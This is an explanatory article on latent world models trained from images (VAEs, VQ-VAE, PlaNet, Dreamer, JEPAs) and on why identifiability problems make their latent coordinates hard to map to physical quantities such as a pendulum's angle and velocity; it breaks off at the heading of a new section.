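# Latent States in World Models Trained from Images: Why They Are Hard to Link to Physical Quantities

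## What is a latent world model, and what would it mean to interpret its state?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, here in response to an agent's actions. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) build such models so that an agent can try out actions in prediction first, where mistakes do little harm. If the agent sees through a camera, predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, and this is largely wasted because thousands of pixels may depend on two or three underlying quantities. A latent world model therefore compresses its observations into a short vector of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that vector changes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field that also includes large video generators.

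The numbers in a latent state are not labeled with physical meanings. Even if a model predicts a pendulum's swing well, an engineer may have no way to read the pendulum's speed from the latent state or check that it stays below a limit. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, consider this a serious handicap because classical control methods need physical variables, and a safety proof about latents with no known physical meaning guarantees nothing about the physical world.

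### A camera watching a pendulum

A rigid rod hangs from a pivot, and a small motor at the pivot can apply a torque. Two numbers describe the pendulum at any moment: its angle $\theta$, measured from the hanging position, and its angular velocity $\omega$. Together they form the physical state, $s = (\theta, \omega)$. Given the physical parameters (the rod's length and mass, the drag at the pivot, the strength of gravity) and the torque $a_t$, the state at one time step fixes the state at the next:

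$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{dyn}_{phys}(s_t, a_t).$$

The model receives images and torques, but never the physical state $s_t$. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers. An unknown function called the observation map produces each frame from the physical state, $x_t = \mathrm{obs}(s_t)$. This function captures everything that determines how an angle appears in the picture, including the rod's colour, the lighting and the camera's position.

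In the simplest design the model consists of three networks. The encoder maps an image to a latent state, the latent dynamics map a latent state and an action to the next latent state, and the decoder maps a latent state back to an image:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = \mathrm{dyn}(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathrm{dec}(z_{t+1}).$$

Peper and colleagues define a world model as the chain $\mathrm{dec} \circ \mathrm{dyn} \circ \mathrm{enc}$ and leave the action out of the notation. To predict further ahead, one encodes a single starting point and applies $\mathrm{dyn}$ repeatedly. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls this imagined sequence a rollout and keeps the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment.

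A single frame of the pendulum shows its angle $\theta$ but not its angular velocity $\omega$. Barring motion blur, a rod at 30 degrees looks the same whether it is swinging left, swinging right or standing still at the top of its arc. An encoder that reads one frame at a time, as in the simple chain, therefore cannot recover $\omega$. It needs several frames or a memory of earlier ones.

### How training shapes the latent state

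Most autoencoder-based world models descend from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder does not output a latent vector directly. For each latent coordinate $j$ it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and the model then draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. Writing the random draw this way lets the training gradient pass through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to the encoder. Training maximises, for each image $x$,

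$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over latents, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images, and $p(z)$ is a fixed prior, usually a standard normal in every coordinate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model.

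The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with a fixed variance $\tau^2$, the term equals the average of $-\|x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|^2 / 2\tau^2$ over the draws of $z$, plus a constant, where $\|x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|^2$ is the squared error summed over pixels. The variance $\tau^2$ sets the balance between pixel errors and the KL term, as *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains.

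For a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior, the KL term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A coordinate avoids any penalty only when $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image, in which case it is pure noise and carries no information. A coordinate that encodes something precisely is penalised. With $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$, for example, the penalty for that image is about 3.8 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Training favours encoding this information only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty. The objective does not include $\theta$ or $\omega$.

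The VQ-VAE of van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, replaces the random continuous latent with a lookup. The model holds a codebook of $K$ learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The encoder produces a vector $z_e(x)$, the model finds the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder receives that entry instead:

$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|z_e(x) - e_j\|.$$

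For images the encoder produces a grid of such vectors, one for each patch. In one of their experiments a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a book of 512 entries, a reduction in bits by a factor of about 43. The loss, which training now minimises, has three parts:

$$-\log p(x|z_q(x)) \;+\; \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e]\|^2.$$

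The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks the gradient, so the middle part moves only the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the last part moves only the encoder's output towards the entry. The nearest-neighbour choice has no gradient, so the method copies the gradient at the decoder's input back to the encoder. (The original paper prints the reconstruction part without its minus sign; *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) correctly describes it as a negative log-likelihood.) With a uniform prior over the codes, the KL term is the constant $\log K$ and does not affect training.

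With the codebook, the model encodes an image of the pendulum as a grid of index numbers. These numbers are only labels, so entries 17 and 18 need not stand for similar patches. Anyone trying to read the pendulum's angle from the latent state has to look for it in the pattern of codes across the grid.

### From *World Models* to Dreamer

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularised the latent approach in *World Models*, although earlier work they cite had already used an autoencoder's bottleneck to control a pendulum from pixels. They collected 10,000 episodes of random play in a car-racing game and trained a VAE to compress each 64 by 64 frame into a latent vector of 32 numbers; for a task in the shooter game Doom they used 64. A separate recurrent network, which updates a memory $h_t$ at every step, learned to predict a probability distribution over the next latent vector from the current one,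 the action and the memory. The paper's online version let readers move a slider for each latent number and watch the decoded picture change, which is an informal way to explore what the number represents.

The racing results fit the point about velocity. A linear controller that received only the latent vector of the current frame wobbled and scored 632 on average over 100 tracks. One that also received the memory scored 906, enough to count as solving the game. Some of that gain may come from the controller's greater capacity, since adding a hidden layer to the controller without the memory raised its score to 788. But Ha and Schmidhuber's own explanation is that the VAE's latent describes a single moment and has little predictive power.

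In that design the VAE learned from single frames and the dynamics came afterwards. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained the parts together, in an agent named PlaNet. Its core is the recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(z_t|h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t|h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t \sim p(x_t|h_t, z_t).$$

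At each step the memory advances without looking at the new image. From the memory alone the model predicts a distribution for $z_t$. Once the image arrives, the encoder $q$ produces a corrected distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from memory and latent together. In a rollout no images arrive, and the model carries on with its own predictions $\hat{z}_t$. The objective sums, over time steps,

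$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t|h_t,z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big)\big],$$

with a similar term for predicting the reward. It looks like the VAE objective with one substitution. The KL term no longer compares the encoder's output with a fixed normal distribution; it compares it with what the dynamics predicted. That comparison is what trains the dynamics, and it also pushes the encoder towards latents that are easy to predict.

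Hafner and colleagues argue that the latent state needs both a random part and a deterministic part, which serves as memory, because purely random transitions make it hard to carry information across many steps and purely deterministic ones cannot represent several possible futures. On their six simulated control tasks, the agent failed to learn at all without the random part, and the deterministic part helped on every task. In PlaNet, the deterministic part has 200 units and the random part has 30 dimensions, so a model of this size would use 230 numbers to represent a pendulum, which two numbers can describe. The pendulum's angular velocity, which cannot be read from a single frame, could be stored in either part or split between them, so a finding about one part may not hold for the other.

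The Dreamer agents built on this structure. According to Peper and colleagues, Dreamer improved on PlaNet by passing gradients back through imagined trajectories, and DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian latents with categorical ones, which made part of the state a set of discrete choices. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, is still a recurrent state-space model trained with reconstruction and reward, and is the version researchers most often examine. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, replaces the recurrent network with transformers but still predicts in a latent space that it learns by reconstructing video.

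A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops the decoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the objective that many latent world models share in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Simplified to one frame of input, it is

$$\min_{\mathrm{enc},\,\mathrm{dyn}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{dyn}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t), a_t) - \mathrm{enc}(x_{t+1})\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega.$$

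The squared term penalises the difference between the predicted latent and the latent of the next frame. Minimising it alone allows collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and prediction becomes perfect but useless. The extra term $\Omega$ prevents this. The Dreamer models use reconstruction for this purpose, while a JEPA such as LeWorldModel (2026) uses a regulariser on the embeddings. A JEPA trained on images of the pendulum need not encode the wallpaper behind it. It also produces no decoded image to inspect, so we need another method to find out what its latents contain.

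### What a link to physics can mean

That instrument is usually a probe. A researcher freezes the trained model, runs it on episodes from a simulator that also records the true physical state, and fits a small separate model to predict, say, $\omega$ from the latent state. The score on held-out episodes is commonly R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

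where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always answering with the average scores 0. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates plus a constant. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network; Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use one with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe matters even for a pendulum. Suppose the latent state contains $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which is how the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, describes the angle. For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$, so a linear probe for the angle scores close to 1. If the pendulum goes round the full circle and all angles are equally common, the best linear probe for $\theta$ scores only $6/\pi^2$, about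 0.61. The latent state still contains the full angle, and a nonlinear probe recovers it almost perfectly. A low linear score can therefore mean that the latent state encodes the angle nonlinearly. The same latents can also score differently on a different range of data or with $\sin\theta$ as the target.

If a probe succeeds, the quantity is decodable. This is the weakest sense in which a latent state is "linked to physics", and the most common one in experiments. Decodability shows that the latent state contains the information in a form that a probe of that size can extract.

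A stricter sense requires each physical quantity to have its own coordinate. For example, $z_7$ might be the angle, up to a change of scale or sign, with no other coordinate depending on the angle. Once the scale is known, an engineer could read the quantities directly from the latent state, without a probe. A latent state can be interpretable in the weaker sense but not in this one. If it is $(\theta + \omega,\ \theta - \omega)$, in suitable units, a linear probe recovers both the angle $\theta$ and the velocity $\omega$ exactly, but neither coordinate is an angle or a velocity.

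Both of these senses describe the latent state at one moment, but a world model also has to predict. The remaining sense is that the latent dynamics agree with the physical dynamics. The examples below, for a pendulum that never swings over the top, show that one sense can hold without another.

| Latent state and dynamics | Decodable? | Does each coordinate equal a quantity? | Do the dynamics agree? |
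|---|---|---|---|
| $(\theta, \omega)$, correct dynamics | Both, linearly | Yes | Yes |
| $(\theta+\omega,\ \theta-\omega)$, correct dynamics | Both, linearly | No | Yes |
| $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \omega)$, correct dynamics | $\theta$ in general only nonlinearly, $\omega$ linearly | Only $\omega$ | Yes |
| $(\theta, \omega)$, dynamics that ignore gravity | Both, linearly | Yes | No |
| $\theta$ alone, from a single frame | Only $\theta$ | Only $\theta$ | No, since $\theta$ alone does not fix the next $\theta$ |

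Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a case like the fourth row using a simulated cart with a pole. They used the true state as the latent state and added noise to the true transitions. Task reward fell, but probes still scored perfectly because probing encoded frames does not test the dynamics.

Peper and colleagues state the agreement formally. A world model is physically interpretable, on their definition, if there is a map $v$ from latent states to physical states such that

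$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{phys}(v(z)) \quad \text{for all latent states } z.$$

Predicting the next latent state and then translating it into physical quantities must give the same result as translating the current latent state first and then applying the laws of physics. For a motor-driven pendulum, both the latent model and the physical equations also need the action as an input.

In their definition, $v$ maps into a space of $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the number of degrees of freedom, and they also call the result the minimal set of state variables. This is a slip, because a mechanical system needs two state variables for each degree of freedom, a position and a velocity. The pendulum has one degree of freedom, and with $k = 1$ no $v$ could keep both $\theta$ and $\omega$. The equation would then have no physical dynamics to refer to. Their own cart-and-pole system has two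 degrees of freedom and, as they report, four state dimensions. The definition works if $k$ counts state variables.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider run the translation in the opposite direction. Let $r(s) = \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{obs}(s))$ be the map from a physical state to its latent state. They call a model faithful if

$$\mathrm{dyn}(r(s), a) = r(\mathrm{dyn}_{phys}(s, a)) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and actions } a,$$

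and if $r$ is injective, meaning that different physical states never share a latent state. Put in words, encoding after a true step must equal predicting after encoding. With an encoder that reads one frame, $r$ cannot be injective for the pendulum, because $\omega$ never reaches the latent state. They therefore give the encoder the whole past of images and actions. The map $r$ is then well defined only if the latent state depends on that past solely through the present physical state, which is an idealisation for a network with a memory.

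In both definitions, the equation is not enough by itself. The second equation holds even if the encoder collapses, mapping every image to the same latent vector, and the dynamics leave that vector unchanged. Requiring injectivity excludes this case. The first equation also has a trivial solution. For a pendulum without a motor, let $v$ map every latent state to "hanging at rest". A pendulum hanging at rest stays at rest, so the equation holds, but $v$ gives no information about the images. Peper and colleagues exclude this case with a requirement they leave implicit, that $v$ applied to an encoded observation return the state that produced the observation.

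With that requirement, the second definition is stricter. If a model is faithful, the inverse of $r$ serves as $v$ on every latent state that the encoder can produce. For $z = r(s)$, the prediction $\mathrm{dyn}(z,a)$ equals $r(\mathrm{dyn}_{phys}(s,a))$, and applying the inverse of $r$ gives $\mathrm{dyn}_{phys}(v(z),a)$. The converse does not follow, because $v$ may ignore part of the latent state, and the predicted value of that part can differ from anything the encoder would produce while the equation for $v$ still holds. For models that are only approximately faithful, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the gap by latent rollout consistency (LRC), the R-squared between latents predicted several steps ahead and latents encoded from the actual observations at those steps. Since the latents of a collapsed model can also be easy to predict, they report LRC together with probes.

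Neither definition requires any coordinate to equal a physical quantity or limits how complicated $v$ may be. A model could satisfy both even if angle and velocity were scrambled across 230 numbers. A suitable $v$ would exist, but the person using the model would still have to find it.

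## Why does training not fix the meaning of the latent coordinates?

Latent states are hard to map to physical quantities because world models can make identical predictions while storing the physical state in different coordinates. Given one trained model, it is easy to construct others that do this. They all have the same prediction error, so training to minimise that error does not favour the model whose coordinates an engineer could read.

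### The same model in other coordinates

Take any invertible map $\varphi$ from the latent space to itself and build a second model from the first:

$$\mathrm{enc}' = \varphi \circ \mathrm{enc}, \qquad \mathrm{dyn}'(z, a) = \varphi\big(\mathrm{dyn}(\varphi^{-1}(z), a)\big), \qquad \mathrm{dec}' = \mathrm{dec} \circ \varphi^{-1}.$$

The new encoder computes the old latent state and passes it through $\varphi$. The new dynamics undo $\varphi$, take the old step and apply $\varphi$ again. The new decoder undoes $\varphi$ and draws the old picture. In the full chain every $\varphi$ cancels against a $\varphi^{-1}$:

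$$\mathrm{dec}'(\mathrm{dyn}'(\mathrm{enc}'(x), a)) = \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{dyn}(\mathrm{enc}(x), a)).$$

The same cancellation happens at every step of a longer rollout, so the two models predict the same images for every sequence of actions. No amount of image and action data can distinguish them. The formal definitions of physical interpretability and faithfulness don't distinguish them either, because if $v$ translates the old latents into physical quantities, then $v \circ \varphi^{-1}$ translates the new ones.

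The pendulum shows how different the two versions can look. For small swings without friction or torque, let $p$ be the pendulum's position and $u$ its angular velocity divided by its natural frequency. The pair $(p, u)$ then moves clockwise round a circle at constant speed. Released from rest at $(1, 0)$, the pendulum passes through the bottom a quarter of a period later, at $(0, -1)$. Suppose the first model takes a few frames at a time as input and its latent state is exactly $(p, u)$.

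Let $\varphi$ be a clockwise rotation by 45 degrees, which sends $(p, u)$ to $\big((p+u)/\sqrt2,\ (u-p)/\sqrt2\big)$. The starting state becomes $(0.71, -0.71)$, and a quarter of a period later the latent state is $(-0.71, -0.71)$. Neither position nor velocity has its own coordinate, but a linear probe recovers both exactly. The same was true of the earlier latents $(\theta+\omega,\ \theta-\omega)$.

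Another choice of $\varphi$ turns each point anticlockwise by an angle that grows with its distance $r = \sqrt{p^2+u^2}$ from the origin. If the angle is $(\pi/2)\,r$, a point at distance 1 makes a quarter turn and a point at distance 2 makes a half turn.

| Physical state (position, velocity) | Latent state after the 45-degree rotation | Latent state after the twist |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 0)$ | $(0.35,\ -0.35)$ | $(0.35,\ 0.35)$ |
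| $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0.71,\ -0.71)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |
| $(2,\ 0)$ | $(1.41,\ -1.41)$ | $(-2,\ 0)$ |
| $(0,\ -1)$ | $(-0.71,\ -0.71)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |

The twist loses no information. It does not change $r$, so one can undo it by measuring $r$ and rotating back by the corresponding angle. But linear probes perform poorly on the twisted latents. If position and velocity are independent standard normal variables, the best linear probe for position has an R-squared of only about 0.32, or about 0.01 if the twist is $\pi r$ instead of $(\pi/2)\,r$. A researcher who relied on linear probes would conclude that this model hardly represents position, although its predictions match those of the first model pixel for pixel.

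The overall distribution of the latents does not reveal the twist either. The density of a two-dimensional standard normal depends only on $r$, and the twist rotates each thin ring around the origin by its own angle, so standard normal latents remain standard normal.

The physical version of this pendulum cannot be recognised by simpler equations of motion. A time step is a rotation about the origin, and applying it before or after $\varphi$ gives the same result, so all three versions have the same linear dynamics. With friction, some versions would have simpler equations than others, but the simplest equations need not be the ones in physical variables. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proves the corresponding result for joint-embedding models: if latent prediction is exact, applying any bijection to the encoder and the dynamics keeps it exact, though the equations may become longer or shorter. Huang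 proposes choosing the coordinates with the simplest adequate dynamics, but says that this does not guarantee physically meaningful ones.

The argument assumes that the networks can represent the transformed model. They usually can if the transformation is a rotation, because the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder are linear, so their weights can include the rotation. A twist is harder for them to represent, and gradient training may rarely find one. That would narrow the range of $\varphi$ in practice, but the architecture and the optimiser would cause the narrowing, and neither has any built-in connection to positions or velocities.

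Real objectives also contain more than prediction error, and the extra terms rule out some choices of $\varphi$:

- Stretching a coordinate changes the KL term of a VAE. The rotation and the twist both leave the prior as it is, and if the encoder could output any distribution at all, neither would change the KL term.
- In PlaNet, stretching a coordinate by a factor of ten stretches the encoder's distribution and the predicted one alike, so the KL term stays the same. The deterministic memory $h_t$ is not a random variable in any KL term.
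- In a VQ-VAE, one can rotate the encoder's outputs and the codebook vectors together. All distances between them stay the same, and so does the loss. One can also renumber the codebook entries at will.

### Does it help to ask for independent coordinates?

Statisticians faced this problem decades before anyone trained a world model. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is at least zero. Heads comes up 69% of the time both when $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$ and when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 4$. Someone who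 sees only the tosses can learn the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ but cannot learn $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately.

Independent Gaussian factors have the same problem. If the observations are a linear mixture $x = As$ of standard normal factors $s$, rotating the factors and undoing the rotation in $A$ leaves the distribution of $x$ unchanged. In the linear case, such rotations can be ruled out by assuming that the factors are independent but not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near the middle, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover the original factors, up to their order, sign and scale.

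A camera does not produce linear mixtures, and for nonlinear ones the cure stops working. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999; Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, calls the solution "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure. A short construction shows why. Take any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ computed from the images, however badly they mix the true factors. Keep $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ by

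$$y = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

the fraction of cases with the same $x_1$ in which the second variable is no larger than $x_2$. Whatever $x_1$ is, this fraction takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, so $y$ is independent of $x_1$. The pair $(x_1, y)$ contains the same information as $(x_1, x_2)$, and its coordinates are independent. Since $x_1$ was arbitrary, any variable can pass for an independent component. The sum of a cart's position and its pole's angle would do. The 1999 paper also gives an identifiable version of the problem, at the price of strong restrictions on the mixing function.

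The best-known form of this result in machine learning comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Let the true factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, with $d > 1$, be independent, so that their density is $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. The proof constructs them in steps:

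1. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function. The results are uniform between 0 and 1. Call this map $g$.
2. Pass each of these through the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes them standard normal. Call this map $h$.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. The result is still standard normal, but every coordinate now mixes all the factors.
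4. Undo $h$ and then $g$, so that each coordinate has its original distribution again.

The full map is $f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$. For example, suppose images show a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $A$ be the 45-degree rotation from before. The centre $(0.5, 0.5)$ does not move. The point $(0.9, 0.5)$ becomes $(1.28, 0)$ in the normal scale, $(0.91, -0.91)$ after the rotation, and $(0.82, 0.18)$ at the end. Moving the ball sideways therefore changes both new coordinates. Yet the new pair is still uniform over the square, and a generator that samples such a pair, applies $f^{-1}$ and renders the ball produces the same images with the same frequencies. The uniform distribution on the square is not rotationally symmetric, so the theorem also shows that a non-Gaussian prior is not enough to fix the meaning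 of the coordinates.

A method trained only on these images cannot be disentangled with respect to both $z$ and $f(z)$, and the images don't determine which it should match. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, add that infinite data would not help. They also note that the theorem covers arbitrary ways of turning factors into images, while real scenes have structure, so a model with suitable inductive biases (preferences built into its architecture or training) might settle on $z$ rather than $f(z)$. Their experiments with more than 12,000 models examine whether existing methods have such biases.

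Two of the theorem's assumptions fit world models poorly. It assumes that the factors are independent, but a controller that balances a pole makes the pole's velocity depend on its angle. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. The theorem also assumes separate images, while world models are trained on sequences of images and actions.

The change of coordinates described earlier also applies to sequences, because it transforms the dynamics along with everything else. Temporal data help identify the right coordinates only when combined with an assumption about the dynamics that the wrong coordinates would violate, such as that each coordinate evolves independently of the others. A pendulum violates this assumption even in the right coordinates, because its next angle depends on its velocity.

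Giving the model the actions does not fix the coordinates either. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) analyses a simple world in which the latent state is standard normal and follows $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$, with Gaussian noise $\xi_t$. Rotating the latents by any $U$ gives an equation of the same form, with $UAU^\top$ in place of $A$ and $UB$ in place of $B$. The effect of each action rotates with the state, so the paper calls the rotational symmetry unavoidable.

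### Why a real VAE prefers some axes

In trained VAEs, however, single coordinates often do correspond to something recognisable, such as the direction in which a face is looking. This would be unlikely to happen by chance if rotating the latent coordinates left the objective unchanged.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to a simplification in the usual implementation. With a standard normal prior, the ideal VAE objective does not change if the encoder's whole distribution rotates and the decoder undoes the rotation. But the usual encoder outputs one spread $\sigma_j$ per coordinate, so its noise is independent across coordinates. Rotating such noise generally makes it correlated, which this encoder cannot represent. The implemented objective therefore depends on the orientation of the latent space. Rolínek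 and colleagues suspect that people adopted independent noise for convenience, hence the "by accident" in the title.

Their worked example has a decoder that turns two latents $(x, y)$ into three pixels, $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Noise in the latents produces an expected squared pixel error of

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2.$$

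Less noise would reduce the error, but the KL term penalises small spreads through $-\log\sigma_x^2 - \log\sigma_y^2$, so for a given penalty the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ is constant. If that product is 1, the best allocation makes $x$ precise and $y$ noisy, with an error of 24.5. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the two sensitivities to 30.5 and 22.5. They still add up to 53, but they are nearly equal, so giving the coordinates different noise levels helps little. The lowest achievable error is then 52.4, more than twice as high. The best rotation is about 5 degrees from the original axes, where the two latents change the pixels in perpendicular directions and the error is 23.2.

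Rolínek and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the optimum always has this form. One assumption is that every coordinate is either precise or pure noise, which they found held for at least 90% of training time on all their data sets. The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in the data, then the next greatest at right angles to it, and so on. A VAE does this locally, around each image.

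The best evidence for the mechanism is a control experiment that replaced the independent noise with noise that could be correlated and adjusted the KL term to match. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The scores vary a lot between runs, and 0.33 is not high, but the proposed mechanism predicts the drop.

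So the axes of a VAE are not arbitrary. What selects them, though, is squared pixel error, and this can disagree with physics. Imagine a cart with a pole on it, filmed from the side. The cart's position $c$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ vary independently, each scaled to a variance of 1. A small change in $c$ moves the image of the cart and the image of the pole, while a change in $\theta$ moves only the pole. Say that the pole's image shifts by $c + \theta$ and that a unit shift costs 10 units of squared pixel error for the cart, which is large and bright, and 1 unit for the pole. The total sensitivity of the image to small changes is then

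$$10c^2 + (c+\theta)^2 = 11c^2 + 2c\theta + \theta^2.$$

The preferred axes are those in which the mixed term disappears. The first is $0.995\,c + 0.10\,\theta$, about 6 degrees away from the pure cart position. If we repaint the cart in a fainter colour, so that the penalty for a unit shift of the cart is also 1, the first axis becomes $0.85\,c + 0.53\,\theta$. This axis is 32 degrees away from the pure cart position and clearly mixes the two quantities, even though the forces, masses and equations of motion are the same.

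In some scenes, nothing favors the physical coordinates over other axes. For example, if two identical balls move independently without overlapping, their positions affect the pixels equally, so the sum and difference of the positions are as good a pair of axes as the positions themselves.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over from VAEs to world models with memory. The mechanism requires noise in the latents and a penalty on precision. In PlaNet, it could affect the random part of the latent state, but the deterministic part has no noise of its own. If the memory is a recurrent network with a separate gate for each unit, the gates also make the network depend on the choice of axes, because it cannot exactly represent every rotated version of itself. I know of no argument that those axes should correspond to physical quantities.

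### JEPAs and linear maps

A JEPA's prediction error is a distance between latents, so a change of coordinates can change its size. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds this change for invertible linear maps. If a JEPA predicts perfectly, multiplying its latents by any invertible matrix $A$ and adjusting the dynamics to match gives another JEPA that predicts perfectly. If its predictions are imperfect, the new loss lies between $\sigma_{\min}^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ times the old one, where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $A$ stretches any direction. Doubling one coordinate raises the loss at most fourfold. Halving every coordinate cuts the loss to a quarter, which is a first step towards collapse, so the regulariser has to fix the scale. A rotation doesn't stretch any direction, so it leaves the squared error unchanged.

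A regulariser can remove some of this freedom. LeJEPA, for example, pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. According to *DSReg* (2026), LeJEPA recovers the true latents up to a linear map if those latents are Gaussian. That excludes the twist, but each learned coordinate can still mix several true ones.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the linear ambiguity in trained models. They trained separate JEPAs on photographs of the same objects from viewpoints 160 degrees apart, then fitted one matrix to translate the first model's latents into the second's. On held-out objects the translation reached an R-squared of 0.89. This would fit two models that had learned the same content in different coordinates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks:

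- Models with other objectives aligned about as well or better on the same photographs. A masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches of an image, scored 0.88, and a contrastive model called MoCo v3 scored 0.99.
- Shuffling all the pixels, which destroys the objects, still left a score of 0.62.
- For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one table in the paper gives 0.87 and another 0.49.
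- A classifier moved from one model to the other scored 51.7% with the translation and 49.6% without it. If the coordinates really differed by an arbitrary matrix, the translation should have made a much larger difference.

The algebra does not depend on these experiments. Even a perfect translation between two models' latent states would show only that the states correspond, and the coordinates in both models could still mix position and velocity.

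### One quantity in many coordinates

When a rotation mixes two latents, a reader might still work out which quantities were combined, but this is harder with three. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, a rotation turns the azimuth $a$, skin brightness $s$ and hair length $h$ of a face into coordinates such as $0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h$. The decoder can reconstruct the face as well as before, but no coordinate corresponds to a single quantity any more.

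This problem is much worse in larger latent states. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, which is 1 for two latents and 496 for the 32 latents of Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model. If one of 32 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance is a car's speed, then after a random rotation of all 32, each new coordinate accounts for about 3% of the variance in speed on average, although together they still account for 100%. Ha and Schmidhuber's slider test cannot identify speed in such a distributed representation, because every slider changes the speed a little and many other things as well.

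A linear probe can still find the speed after a rotation, because each quantity corresponds to a single direction in the latent space. After a twist, no single direction corresponds to the speed, so the probe has to be nonlinear.

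## Which physical quantities does image compression lose or hide?

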